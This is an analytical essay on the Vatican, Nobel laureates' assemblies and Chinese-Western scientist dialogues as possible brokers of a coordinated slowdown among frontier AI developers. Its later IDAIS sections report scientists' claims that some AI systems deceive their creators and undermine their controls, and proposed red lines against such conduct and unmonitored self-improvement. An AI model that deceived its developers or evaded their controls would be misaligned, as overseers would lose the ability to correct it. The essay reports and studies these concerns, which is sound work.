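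Other critics think Anthropic has promised far too little. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers said Anthropic was racing to build the self-improving AI it warned about. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

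Anthropic's answer to the charge about February appears in a passage that Downes quotes in his commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The company says that one laboratory pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. This may well be true, but any company could use the same argument to avoid slowing down first. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic would hold back if others did, since nobody has yet offered it that deal.

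Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is friendlier to the plan but considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate. He supports two of Amodei's positions that are hard to reconcile with simple self-interest, because a company seeking a lenient law would normally oppose them. Amodei wants any federal law to let states impose stricter safety rules in most areas, and he says complying with the law should not protect AI companies from lawsuits over harm they cause.

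### Chinese developers

All six companies that signed the White House accord are American, and Amodei's second request covers only companies in democratic countries. Both leave out Chinese developers, whose best models are some months behind. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He believes the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and he wants to preserve that lead by restricting exports of advanced chips.

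If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers might not catch up as fast as expected, because some of them use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters reported in November that an American official considered this the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed, while people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several. Slower improvement in American models would also slow Chinese companies to the extent that they depend on those models, but a developer with good methods of its own would catch up.

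The American and Chinese governments have begun to cooperate in a limited way. Amodei's second essay welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But he calls for talks while also supporting tighter controls on chips, so a Chinese official could reasonably suspect that a slowdown was meant to keep China behind.

### Which obstacles a moral institution could reduce

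A moral institution could help most by easing the suspicion that a company is writing rules for its own benefit. Karpf asks who should set the pace, and an academy with no shares in AI companies would be a better choice than the leading company. The academy could define the waiting period and choose the technical threshold. The NIH relied on an academy committee in a similar way in the 1970s. The AI companies would still have to supply much of the expertise, so the academy would need to publish its reasoning and disclose who had advised it.

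Changing the US government's position would be harder. An administration that prefers self-regulation might reject a bill no matter who drafted it. Public support from religious leaders could make limits on AI more acceptable to some voters and legislators, as *Pacem in Terris* may have done for disarmament. But only a legislature can require every developer to wait, and antitrust agencies and courts will decide which agreements are lawful.

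Pressure from investors and customers was probably the main reason Anthropic chose 14 days over 60, and no moral institution can relieve that pressure. An institution with competent inspectors could help indirectly by making rivals' promises easier to believe. METR already does some of this work and knows far more about AI models than a church does.

A neutral go-between may have its best opportunity with China. Chinese developers have little reason to trust a plan that American executives designed alongside export controls, and American companies cannot offer to relax those controls in return for restraint. An institution with contacts in both countries could at least find out which limits Chinese developers would consider if the same limits applied to everyone. Chinese and Western scientists have already discussed such limits unofficially, but any deal involving chips would need both governments'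 agreement.

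## The Vatican's meetings with AI companies and scientists

By the time the leading AI companies began to discuss slowing down in September 2026, the Vatican had been talking to people in their industry for about ten years. It had hosted private conversations, written a code of ethics and published a long papal letter on AI. In July it had lent its grounds to a conference that called for a "coordinated slowdown" of frontier development. Few moral institutions have had this much contact with the companies. But most of that contact was between the Church and the industry, whereas a broker helps competitors reach agreement with each other.

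### Private dialogues and the Rome Call

At the Minerva Dialogues, technology executives and engineers meet clergy and theologians to discuss where their work is leading. Cusimano Love (2026) writes in *The Pope’s Historic Encyclical* that the Church has convened them for more than a decade. Pope Francis received the participants in March 2023 and the Vatican published his speech, but the discussions are confidential. Executives can probably admit more there than on a public stage beside a competitor. Pugwash was also confidential, but its members left letters and reports to governments that historians use to debate its influence. The Minerva Dialogues have left no comparable public record, so outsiders cannot tell whether they ever changed a company's decision.

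A less secluded series of conferences in Rome deals with AI, ethics and corporate governance. Part of the June 2025 meeting took place at the Vatican, and executives from leading AI companies attended, according to Catholic News Service's *Pope*. Pope Leo XIV, elected about six weeks earlier, sent a written message. In the passages the news service quoted, he distinguished having data from having wisdom and did not discuss competition between the companies attending.

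The Rome Call for AI Ethics is the main text that the Vatican has asked companies to sign. The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body, launched it in February 2020. Signatories promise to respect principles such as accountability, inclusiveness, impartiality and privacy. Cusimano Love names Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Salesforce among the signatories. Of these, Microsoft is the closest to a frontier developer, because it is a major investor in OpenAI and trains its own models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are not usually named as signatories, and there is no good evidence that any of them has signed.

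The Academy persuaded direct competitors, including Microsoft and IBM, to adopt the same text. But the text committed them to little, since each company can apply the principles as it understands them, without inspectors and regardless of what its rivals do. The Call also came almost three years before ChatGPT, when few people outside the laboratories were worried about the speed of development. Vatican News' *Archbishop Pegoraro* reports that the Academy's president, Renzo Pegoraro, thinks the current debate has given the Call "very strong confirmation". That may be true of its principles, but it isn't evidence that any signatory builds AI differently because of them.

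### What Leo means by "disarming" AI

Leo devoted much of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), dated 15 May 2026, to AI. He presented it in person ten days later, which Cusimano Love describes as unprecedented. According to Pontifical Mission Societies' *Pope Leo Issues 'Magnifica humanitas' Urging the Disarmament of AI*, he told the audience that he had listened to scientists, engineers, teachers, political leaders and families before writing it. He had come to believe that AI "needs to be disarmed", and he compared disarming it with the Church's long campaign for nuclear disarmament.

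In paragraph 110, Leo defines disarming AI as freeing it from a mentality of "armed" competition, which he considers economic and cognitive as well as military. He describes "a race for ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets", driven by the desire for geopolitical or commercial dominance. That is a fair description of the competition between frontier developers. Leo does not ask anyone to reject the technology, but he says that regulating it is not enough, because AI must also escape monopolistic control and become open to public debate. In paragraph 107 he makes a related point about companies that try to give their models good values, writing that a more moral AI will not be enough if "that morality is determined by a few".

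Paragraph 200 is about war, and its three requirements are more specific. People must be able to trace every decision to a human who is accountable for it, the use of force must remain under effective human control, and countries must develop a shared framework to curb the AI arms race. The first two resemble what the ICRC has asked of governments. An army could meet the first by recording who approved each strike and what information they relied on.

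It is much harder to say what a company would have to do to comply with paragraph 110. Leo sets no limit on computing power, no waiting period between models and no date, and nobody can measure a competitive mentality. A pope writing for the whole world can reasonably leave such details to others, but two developers that both admired the encyclical could still disagree about whether either was holding back.

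Leo's idea of disarmament also differs from the slowdown that the companies discussed in September, because he objects to the concentration of control over AI as well as to the race. If five companies privately agreed to train new models less often, they would ease the race but leave control as concentrated as before. Spreading control more widely could make restraint harder, because each additional developer could defect. If each is independently 90 percent likely to comply, the chance that all do falls from 59 percent with five developers to 35 percent with ten. A mediator who took the encyclical seriously would therefore have to insist on public oversight of any bargain between the leading companies. This would probably produce a better agreement for the public, though a slower and more difficult one for the companies.

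### The launch and the Vatican's AI commission

Vatican officials wanted a leading AI company to speak at the launch on 25 May, and chose Anthropic because it appeared to make ethics a priority. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported this in *Anthropic一直在积极游说梵蒂冈考虑人工智能意识* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. Dario Amodei declined to appear, but Christopher Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who studies how AI models work internally, accepted. According to Cusimano Love, Olah was already regularly consulting Catholic thinkers about the ethics of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

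Olah told the audience that researchers were finding structures inside AI models that mirror results from human neuroscience, as well as evidence of introspection. This was a pointed choice of subject, because Leo had written in paragraph 99 that AI systems have no experiences, feel neither joy nor pain and do not know from within what love or responsibility means. The launch put the Pope and one developer on the same stage with different views about what AI is. None of Anthropic's competitors joined them, so the event could do little for relations between the companies.

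The Vatican also set up a commission to coordinate its work on AI. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026) describes the opening meeting on 17 June. The commission brings together four dicasteries (Vatican departments) and three pontifical academies, including the Academy of Sciences. Its members agreed that it should share information within the Holy See and serve as a point of reference for outside initiatives. They planned to list existing projects, work on guidelines for the Vatican's own use of AI, and perhaps create a website. They also wanted open dialogue with scientists and businesses.

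The account mentions no role in disputes between companies. The commission could eventually help a broker, because it puts the Vatican's scientists, ethicists and officials in regular contact and gives companies an obvious place to write to. But in June it was still listing the Holy See's own AI projects, so it was a long way from being able to draft the terms of a training pause.

### The assembly at Castel Gandolfo

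From 14 to 16 July, more than 200 people took part in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War. They spent the first two days in closed meetings on the papal estate at Castel Gandolfo, outside Rome, and ended with a public ceremony at Rome's city hall.

The Vatican hosted the meeting, but most of the organisers came from the movement against nuclear weapons. Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026) credits the initiative to International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), which won the 1985 Nobel Peace Prize, and to an existing assembly of laureates. In *Nobel laureates call pope’s encyclical a ‘clarion call’*, Mares lists other co-sponsors, including the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, Harvard Medical School, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and two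 Catholic universities. Pugwash was an organising partner, and its secretary general, Karen Hallberg, compares the present moment to the dawn of the nuclear age in Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*.

The previous assembly took place in Chicago in July 2025, as Clarke (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. Cusimano Love places a laureates' meeting on AI and nuclear weapons in Rome that month, but probably has the year wrong, since the days match those of the Castel Gandolfo assembly. The Chicago participants were mainly concerned with preventing nuclear war, though they also asked states to talk more about the military implications of AI. The Castel Gandolfo assembly a year later gave AI and nuclear weapons equal prominence.

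ANS's *War and AI* (2026) counts 30 Nobel laureates, 30 former heads of state and government, and 20 leading AI experts among those present. If that is right, only about one participant in ten was an AI expert, and not all of the experts worked for a company.

Clarke, ANS and Mares all name Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that sent people. Mares also names Aaru, a start-up that simulates populations with AI. Only Clarke and ANS name OpenAI, but Mares was giving examples, so the accounts are compatible and OpenAI probably did attend.

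It is harder to tell how senior these people were. Clarke calls them experts, ANS calls them representatives, and Pugwash distinguishes "AI industry representatives" from AI workers concerned about current development, but none of these accounts gives a job title. A researcher can explain what a model does and how quickly it is improving, but usually only a chief executive or a board can promise to delay the next one. Nobody has reported that the companies gave their staff authority to negotiate. Without that authority, the closed sessions could inform the developers but not commit them to anything.

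None of the accounts mentions a Chinese developer either. A member of the Russian Academy of Sciences attended, and Mares notes that disarmament advocates welcomed this because of Russia's large nuclear arsenal. But nuclear weapons were only half of the programme, and someone from a leading Chinese laboratory would have mattered more for the half on AI.

### What the Rome Declaration asked for

The participants adopted the Rome Declaration, published as the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). In its governance section, they called on governments, corporations and international organisations to "enable coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development" through shared mechanisms such as verification and both internal and external evaluations.

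The word "enable" makes the request more modest than it first sounds. The participants asked for mechanisms that would let all developers slow down together. They did not ask any company to slow down alone, or say how much slower development should be. The request fits an assurance game, in which each developer would hold back if it could trust its rivals to do the same. The participants did not say who should build or run the mechanisms.

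Another passage is closer to a rule, stating that no organisation should begin "fully-automated recursive self-improvement", in which AI repeatedly improves itself with no human involvement, unless it has the means to monitor such systems and, if necessary, halt them. An outside evaluator could test part of the rule by asking a company to demonstrate that it can stop its systems. But a company that kept one employee in the process could say that its research was not fully automated, and a company that was able to stop its systems could still carry on at any speed.

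The participants also asked developers to publish the principles that guide their models and to accept liability for how well the models follow them. Most of the remaining demands concern nuclear weapons, including a treaty to prohibit the reckless use of AI in nuclear command and the eventual elimination of all nuclear arms. The Declaration supports the norms of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Covering both AI and nuclear weapons helped attract so many laureates and former presidents. It also made the text harder for a frontier developer to endorse, because a company that sells services to the American government would have to take a position on that government's nuclear policy to support slower AI.

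### Who signed it, and whether any company acted on it

Nobel laureates, scientists, religious leaders and former political leaders signed the Declaration at the ceremony on 16 July, according to CADE's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI* (2026). The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) confirms that the former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos and the Congolese doctor Denis Mukwege signed. The published text has no list of signatories, only the phrase "adopted by the participants". Some company employees may therefore have signed as individuals, but there is no report that anyone signed for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

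Clarke's September account does not mention any company adopting the Declaration. It quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, who called the text "a useful starting point" and said its value would depend on what governments and developers did next.

Some of what the participants wanted began to happen soon afterwards. Within two weeks of the ceremony, AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, which also asked for tools to slow development jointly. In September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators. The evidence that the assembly led to either is weaker than the evidence for Pugwash's influence on missile defence, where Soviet scientists testified that Americans had persuaded them. Amodei attributed his own call to faster AI research and the Hugging Face attack. The assembly and the employees may simply have been responding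 to the same developments.

The assembly may have been more useful to the people who attended. Brian Schmidt, a Nobel laureate in physics, said that bringing the groups together had "clarified the risk". David Gross, another physics laureate, focused instead on the public, saying after signing that young people would again be "marching in the streets" if they understood the danger. The Declaration ends with a line from the Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955, and it resembled the Manifesto more than the Pugwash conferences that followed. Pugwash became useful to governments after many meetings, often among the same people, and its public statements sometimes made this harder. A single assembly that ended in front of cameras had little chance of becoming a similar channel.

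### Leo's statements from September to December

Leo had been talking about an "A.I. pause" long before Amodei's call for a slower pace on 12 September made the subject front-page news (Wysocki's *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'* (2026)). On 28 September, flying home from a visit to France, he told journalists that he was not in "panic mode" and could sleep at night. But he said that he did not think the experts' concerns were "fake news" and that people should take them seriously (OSV News' *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real, but panic is not the answer* (2026)).

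He also explained that the Vatican had first created its AI commission to coordinate the use of AI within Vatican City. People from many fields had been getting in touch since the encyclical, he said, and the Vatican was trying to promote "dialogue, study, investigation" so that AI would never become able to destroy humanity. By then the heads of the leading laboratories had publicly agreed that they should slow down, and were looking for a way to do it. Leo had offered Russia and Ukraine a place to meet in 2025, but there is no report that he made the laboratories the same offer.

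On 30 October the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, held a dialogue at the Vatican, in which the commission took part. Before the audience with Leo, the invited experts gave short talks at a small private meeting. According to *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026), the speakers included Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the institute, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Valérie Pisano, who has led the Canadian AI institute Mila. Tegmark recommended positions that the commission might put forward. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the industry, also spoke and agreed with many of Tegmark's recommendations. None of these four worked for a frontier developer.

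Leo then made five points, which the Vatican published as *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026). He began by saying that the future of AI is not predetermined, and that people who see it only as a race to win may forget those they leave behind. He also said that a reliable system is more valuable than an extremely powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control.

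He called his last point perhaps the most urgent. Many of the ethical principles are already known, he said, and the world now needs institutions, especially international ones, that can put them into practice. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026) quotes him as saying this requires "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability". This diagnosis is more useful than another statement of principles would have been, because the Rome Call had supplied principles six years earlier and AI companies went on racing. Leo did not propose that the Holy See become one of these institutions, and he did not say who should create them.

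In the same speech he encouraged the states that were about to meet in Geneva to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. Three weeks later they failed to agree even on a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. One failed appeal is not much evidence about the Pope's influence, particularly since the ICRC and the UN Secretary-General had made similar appeals. But it suggests that Leo was right about institutions, because almost everyone in Geneva already knew the arguments.

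Leo's address to Nobel peace laureates on 2 December was more general. He asked the laureates, who were in Rome for their twentieth world summit, to help make AI "an instrument of peace" (OSV News, *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates to ensure AI becomes ‘an instrument of peace’*, 2026). He described AI as a valuable tool requiring vigilance and asked nothing specific of the companies that build it, according to a Chinese translation of the full speech, *教宗良十四世* (Leo XIV, 2026). His audience included former presidents and leaders of peace organisations, who could spread his message but did not develop AI models and so could not delay them.

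### Doubts about the Vatican's neutrality

The case for the Vatican as a neutral party is that it has no stake in which developer wins. Giribaldi, in *Vatican Hosts Seminar on AI and Ethics*, points out that the Holy See has no military or commercial objectives. Cusimano Love, who advises the Holy See's mission to the United Nations and so is not a detached observer, argues that the Church can speak frankly because it is not selling AI. Both claims are largely correct, but the Vatican could still seem closer to one competitor than to another.

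Anthropic's place at the launch raised that problem, and its private dealings with the Vatican complicated it. In late September the New York Times reported that Olah had seen an advance copy of the encyclical and objected to its position on machine consciousness. Later accounts of the report describe his response differently. The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026) says he considered withdrawing, 凤凰网 says he threatened to, and Hale's newsletter post *NYT* (2026) says he proposed it. Hale's post also says that two participants were the newspaper's sources. Olah did attend, and he and his colleagues lobbied the Pope's advisers to take the possibility of conscious AI seriously. Anthropic would not give the newspaper details of these conversations.

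Anthropic had also been meeting religious scholars elsewhere under non-disclosure agreements, according to The News International's *Could AI be conscious?* (2026). A competitor could reasonably worry about a mediator whose advisers Anthropic had been courting. But although the Vatican had invited the company, the lobbying seems to have failed, at least on the question of AI's status. In October Leo quoted paragraph 99 again and went further, warning that rights or legal personhood for AI systems could obscure human responsibility.

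The disagreement about consciousness would not by itself prevent the Vatican from mediating over the pace of development, since companies can agree on a waiting period without agreeing on whether their models are conscious. The leak is more worrying. Olah's objections were private, but a newspaper reported them within about four months. Whichever side leaked them, a chief executive might now hesitate to tell the Vatican how long a pause the company could accept.

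Because of the partnership with the Future of Life Institute, developers might well also conclude that the Vatican was taking advice mainly from people who wanted them to stop what they were doing. In 2023 the institute organised an open letter that asked all laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. At the October dialogue, Russell said that the leading developers were on a trajectory intended to produce superhuman machines and that "we must turn aside" from it (Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI*). Tegmark thought the Vatican could help steer AI onto a better path. However, the institute's and Russell's criticisms apply to all the leading developers, so they do not favour one company over another.

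Leo has also disagreed openly with President Donald Trump's administration, which argues that nuclear disarmament talks should wait for better conditions. Leo thinks the time for them is always right. Cusimano Love adds that when Vice President JD Vance used St Augustine to justify American attacks on Iran, Leo rejected that reading. On AI, Leo's remark about "fake news" came two weeks after Trump had called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", though Leo did not mention him. Trump's administration would at least have to tolerate any slowdown agreement between American companies, and it could easily present a papal initiative as the work of a political opponent.

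But the two governments still work together. Vatican City State reports that the American embassy to the Holy See promoted a meeting on AI and the future of work, at which Sister Raffaella Petrini, who heads the city state's administration, gave a presentation. The embassies of Australia, Canada, Japan, Britain and Taiwan were partners. The Holy See has diplomatic relations with Taiwan and none with Beijing, so if it tried to bring Chinese developers into an agreement, it would also start with a political handicap that a scientific academy would not have. It does have a channel to the Chinese government through a 2018 agreement on the appointment of bishops.

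Cusimano Love reports that critics in Silicon Valley consider the Church incompetent on AI. In lectures near the Vatican, the investor Peter Thiel claimed that people who propose regulating AI are the Antichrist. Thiel does not run a frontier laboratory, so his opposition is less serious than a refusal from OpenAI or Google would be. But a mediator needs every essential party to accept it, and so far only Anthropic is known to have shared a stage with Pope Leo.

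### Why a mediator need not keep silent

Defenders of a papal role can answer that a mediator can take public positions and still be fair. Cardinal Samoré criticised Argentine and Chilean leaders in the press during the Beagle Channel mediation, and both governments stayed in the talks. Norman Cousins campaigned against nuclear tests while he carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. If Leo had said nothing about AI in order to stay neutral, the companies would have had little reason to seek him out, since his standing on the subject comes from having spoken about it. A broker between competitors needs to treat them equally and keep their secrets, and can do both while saying publicly that racing is dangerous.

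This answer is convincing if the Vatican acts as a host or a witness, but less so if it has to vouch for one company to another. In Kydd's model, rivals discount assurances from a mediator that only wants cooperation. Leo presents responsible development mainly as a duty, which does not depend on what competitors do. If he assured OpenAI that Google would keep a promise to pause, OpenAI might wonder whether he would say so whatever Google intended. The Vatican could avoid this problem by leaving the assurances to an independent evaluator with access to both companies.

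### Convening without mediation

None of the publicly known contacts amounted to mediation. The assembly at Castel Gandolfo came closest, because people from competing laboratories spent two days in closed meetings with others who wanted development to slow down. But the participants wrote a text addressed to the companies, not terms the companies had negotiated with each other. The Rome Call was a standard for companies to adopt separately, and the encyclical was a public appeal. Archbishop Pegoraro said the October meeting was valuable because it brought different perspectives into dialogue, which describes convening rather than mediation.

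Any secret diplomacy by the Vatican could have escaped notice, since almost nobody knew about its part in the talks between Cuba and the United States until the two presidents announced their agreement in 2014. But the AI laboratories had less need of a secret go-between than those governments did, because Amodei and Sam Altman could answer each other in public within a day. The laboratories lacked terms that each could trust the others to keep, and legal permission to agree on them.

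Convening meetings can still lead to mediation. Cousins's mission to Khrushchev grew out of contacts at a conference of private citizens. Vatican officials now know people at several frontier developers, and the Vatican has a commission they can contact. In 1962, though, Washington and Moscow also had urgent questions that an intermediary could carry between them. Several writers have proposed that Leo mediate, but no AI developer is known to have asked the Vatican to take a question to a rival.

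## Dialogues between Chinese and Western AI scientists

No Chinese developer is known to have attended the Vatican's meetings on AI, and every company that signed the White House accord is American. Chinese and Western scientists have had their own channel, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), since October 2023. By April 2026 they had met five times and issued a statement each time. Some of the signatories worked for AI developers, and the scientists presented their proposals directly to Chinese officials. It is much harder to show that the dialogues have led any developer to give something up.

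### Who runs the dialogues and who attends

Four computer scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The organiser, the Safe AI Forum, began as a project of the research group FAR.AI and is now an independent non-profit, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

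The Packard Foundation, an American charity, has helped fund the dialogues, with grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 listed in its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. Local partners have included the Berggruen Institute in Venice and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which itself trains large models. A Chinese partner probably makes it easier to get officials to attend, though it may also give the Chinese side more say over who is invited.

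The founders seem to recruit largely through people they know. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 32 signatories for the 2025 Shanghai meeting, five of them at Tsinghua. Six people, including Bengio, Yao and Russell, signed all of the first four statements. Regular participants can return to an unfinished argument, as the small Soviet-American group did on missile defence. But people who already agree may overestimate how many others share their views.

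Several participants have worked for or advised governments. Fu Ying is a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Zeng Yi has served on a UN advisory body on AI. Two of the Shanghai signatories work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry. Fewer participants come from the companies whose restraint would matter.

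| Dialogue | Signatories from companies that train large models |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | None |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance |
| Venice, September 2024 | Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu; Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Zhu Yibo, co-founder of StepFun; Sam Bowman |

Zhang Peng is the only chief executive in the table. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot signed any of these four statements, although an adviser to Elon Musk's xAI signed in Shanghai.

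### From red lines to delayed releases

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The signatories called for "coordinated global action" on safety research and governance. The request was general, and it was new mainly because Chinese and Western scientists made it together.

In Beijing the following March, they proposed red lines against developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help people build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. The signatories recalled that cooperation during the Cold War had "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". On the second day they presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, and IDAIS reports that the officials were enthusiastic.

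Six months later, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from its Venice meeting, dealt with enforcement. The scientists wanted governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and fund research on verification. They also proposed that each developer demonstrate to its own government that its systems would not cross the red lines. This would shift the burden of proof to developers, so inspectors would no longer have to catch them breaking the rules. An international body could set standards, and countries could close their markets to developers that did not meet them. Losing the American or Chinese market would hurt a developer far more than criticism from scientists.

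A statement signed in Shanghai in July 2025 focused on deception by AI systems. The signatories wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' controls. They asked governments to require safety tests before and after release, and called for red lines that outsiders could verify. They also wanted more research on systems that are safe by design, so that developers would not have to add protections afterwards.

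The London dialogue, held at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026, turned to attacks by criminals, terrorists and others outside governments. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the full statement. The signatories warned that within a year, people with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states. They therefore called on governments and developers to agree on thresholds at which a model would have to be tested, and might be delayed, before release. They wanted these delays written into "a legal compact" rather than left to voluntary promises. Trusted defenders would get the model early and use the delay to repair weaknesses it had found.

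For biology, the signatories recommended screening synthetic DNA orders and removing dangerous material from training data. They also suggested graded oversight modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, with public authorities testing the riskiest systems early.

The London proposal is the closest the dialogues have come to a restraint that a company could put into practice. It is narrower than the one Dario Amodei discussed in September because it would delay wider release but not training. A developer could comply fully while using an unreleased model to build the next one, which Amodei's waiting period is meant to slow down.

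The statement says delays are particularly important for models whose weights anyone can download, since a developer cannot recall them. The strongest such models are Chinese, so Yao and Zhang's signatures suggest that the Chinese participants were not simply defending their country's companies. However, neither Yao nor Zhang runs a developer that would have to wait.

### Whether anyone adopted the proposals

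By the scientists' own account, developers crossed at least one of the red lines. In 2024 the signatories wanted to prohibit systems that could deceive their creators, and sixteen months later they reported that some existing systems were already undermining their creators' controls. The red line on cyberattacks did not hold either. In London they wrote that AI could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser, and they now recommended controlling access to AI with this ability. Their proposals became more practical partly because developers had already built systems that the earlier proposals would have banned.

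Zhipu is the company most likely to have acted on the dialogues. In May 2024, two months after its chief executive signed the Beijing statement, it joined fifteen other companies in making safety commitments that the British and South Korean governments had organised for a summit in Seoul. The companies promised to define what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This resembles a red line, but OpenAI, Google and Meta made the same promise without having signed anything in Beijing, so Zhipu could have made it without the dialogues.

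The Shanghai AI Laboratory is another possible case. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* reports that the laboratory, working with Concordia, a Beijing AI safety organisation, requires tests for extreme risks before release. The laboratory co-hosted the Shanghai dialogue, and Concordia's founder signed the statement. People involved in both the dialogue and the laboratory's work could have taken an idea from one to the other, but they could equally have had it before the dialogue.

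Ya-Qin Zhang has made the strongest claim that the dialogues have influenced governments. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, published by FAR.AI after the Venice meeting, he said that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a "critical and credible source" for their policies. Zhang is well placed to know, but he is a founder of the dialogues and did not name a policy.

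Similar language in official speeches is weaker evidence. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that campaigns for international limits on AI, quotes President Xi Jinping's July 2026 call for measures to "forestall loss of control". The scientists had been warning of this since 2023, but so had others. *Special Edition*, a newsletter on AI safety in China, reports that Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI in April 2025, later publicly warned about losing control of self-improving AI. Zheng signed none of the first four IDAIS statements, so Xi could have heard the argument from someone outside the group.

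The clearest successor to the dialogues is another appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which launched in September 2025 and asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. Its individual signatories include Tang Jie and several other people from the dialogues. Tang's signature matters more than most because he founded Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December.

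### Think-tank talks and the Singapore meetings

American and Chinese specialists were meeting before IDAIS began. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman discuss a track-two dialogue on AI and national security that Edelman has taken part in for seven years. The participants have kept talking through three American presidential terms, which is useful in itself, and they are closer to defence policy than most computer scientists are.

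This work may have helped prepare one official result. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. By then, specialists on both sides had been discussing AI and security for about five years. But neither government wanted to hand that decision to a machine, so both gave up little by agreeing and might have done so without any advice.

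Singapore's government has been more successful than IDAIS at attracting companies. Euronews (2025) reported in May that representatives of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had attended Singapore's conference on AI safety, along with leaders from eleven countries, including the United States and China. The conference produced a list of priorities for research on assessing AI systems, making them trustworthy and controlling them, which competitors can easily agree on because it doesn't require any of them to stop anything they are doing.

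*Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists participants from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, CAICT and the Safe AI Forum, as well as Neil Davison of the HD Centre, the organisation of professional mediators. The process therefore included both AI developers and mediation expertise, and its host, Singapore, has good relations with both Washington and Beijing. Singapore's government is not a moral institution in the sense used here, but it could provide a meeting place for one.

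Older scientific bodies have been less prominent in these contacts. The Royal Society was the venue for the London dialogue, and Pugwash was a partner in the assembly at Castel Gandolfo. Neither event is known to have led to regular talks between American and Chinese developers.

### Why scientists who agree cannot deliver restraint

Travel restrictions make these dialogues harder to hold. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal confidential information. Two of the five IDAIS meetings took place in China, two in England and one in Italy. Scientists can meet in those countries, but American officials and company directors are easier to reach in the United States.

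American export law can also restrict what people say when they do meet. Telling a foreign citizen about controlled technology, even in conversation, may count as exporting it. Published research is exempt, so participants can discuss most of the science of AI safety. The law is a greater problem if they want to design verification methods together, because that could require sharing details of advanced chips or of a company's data centres.

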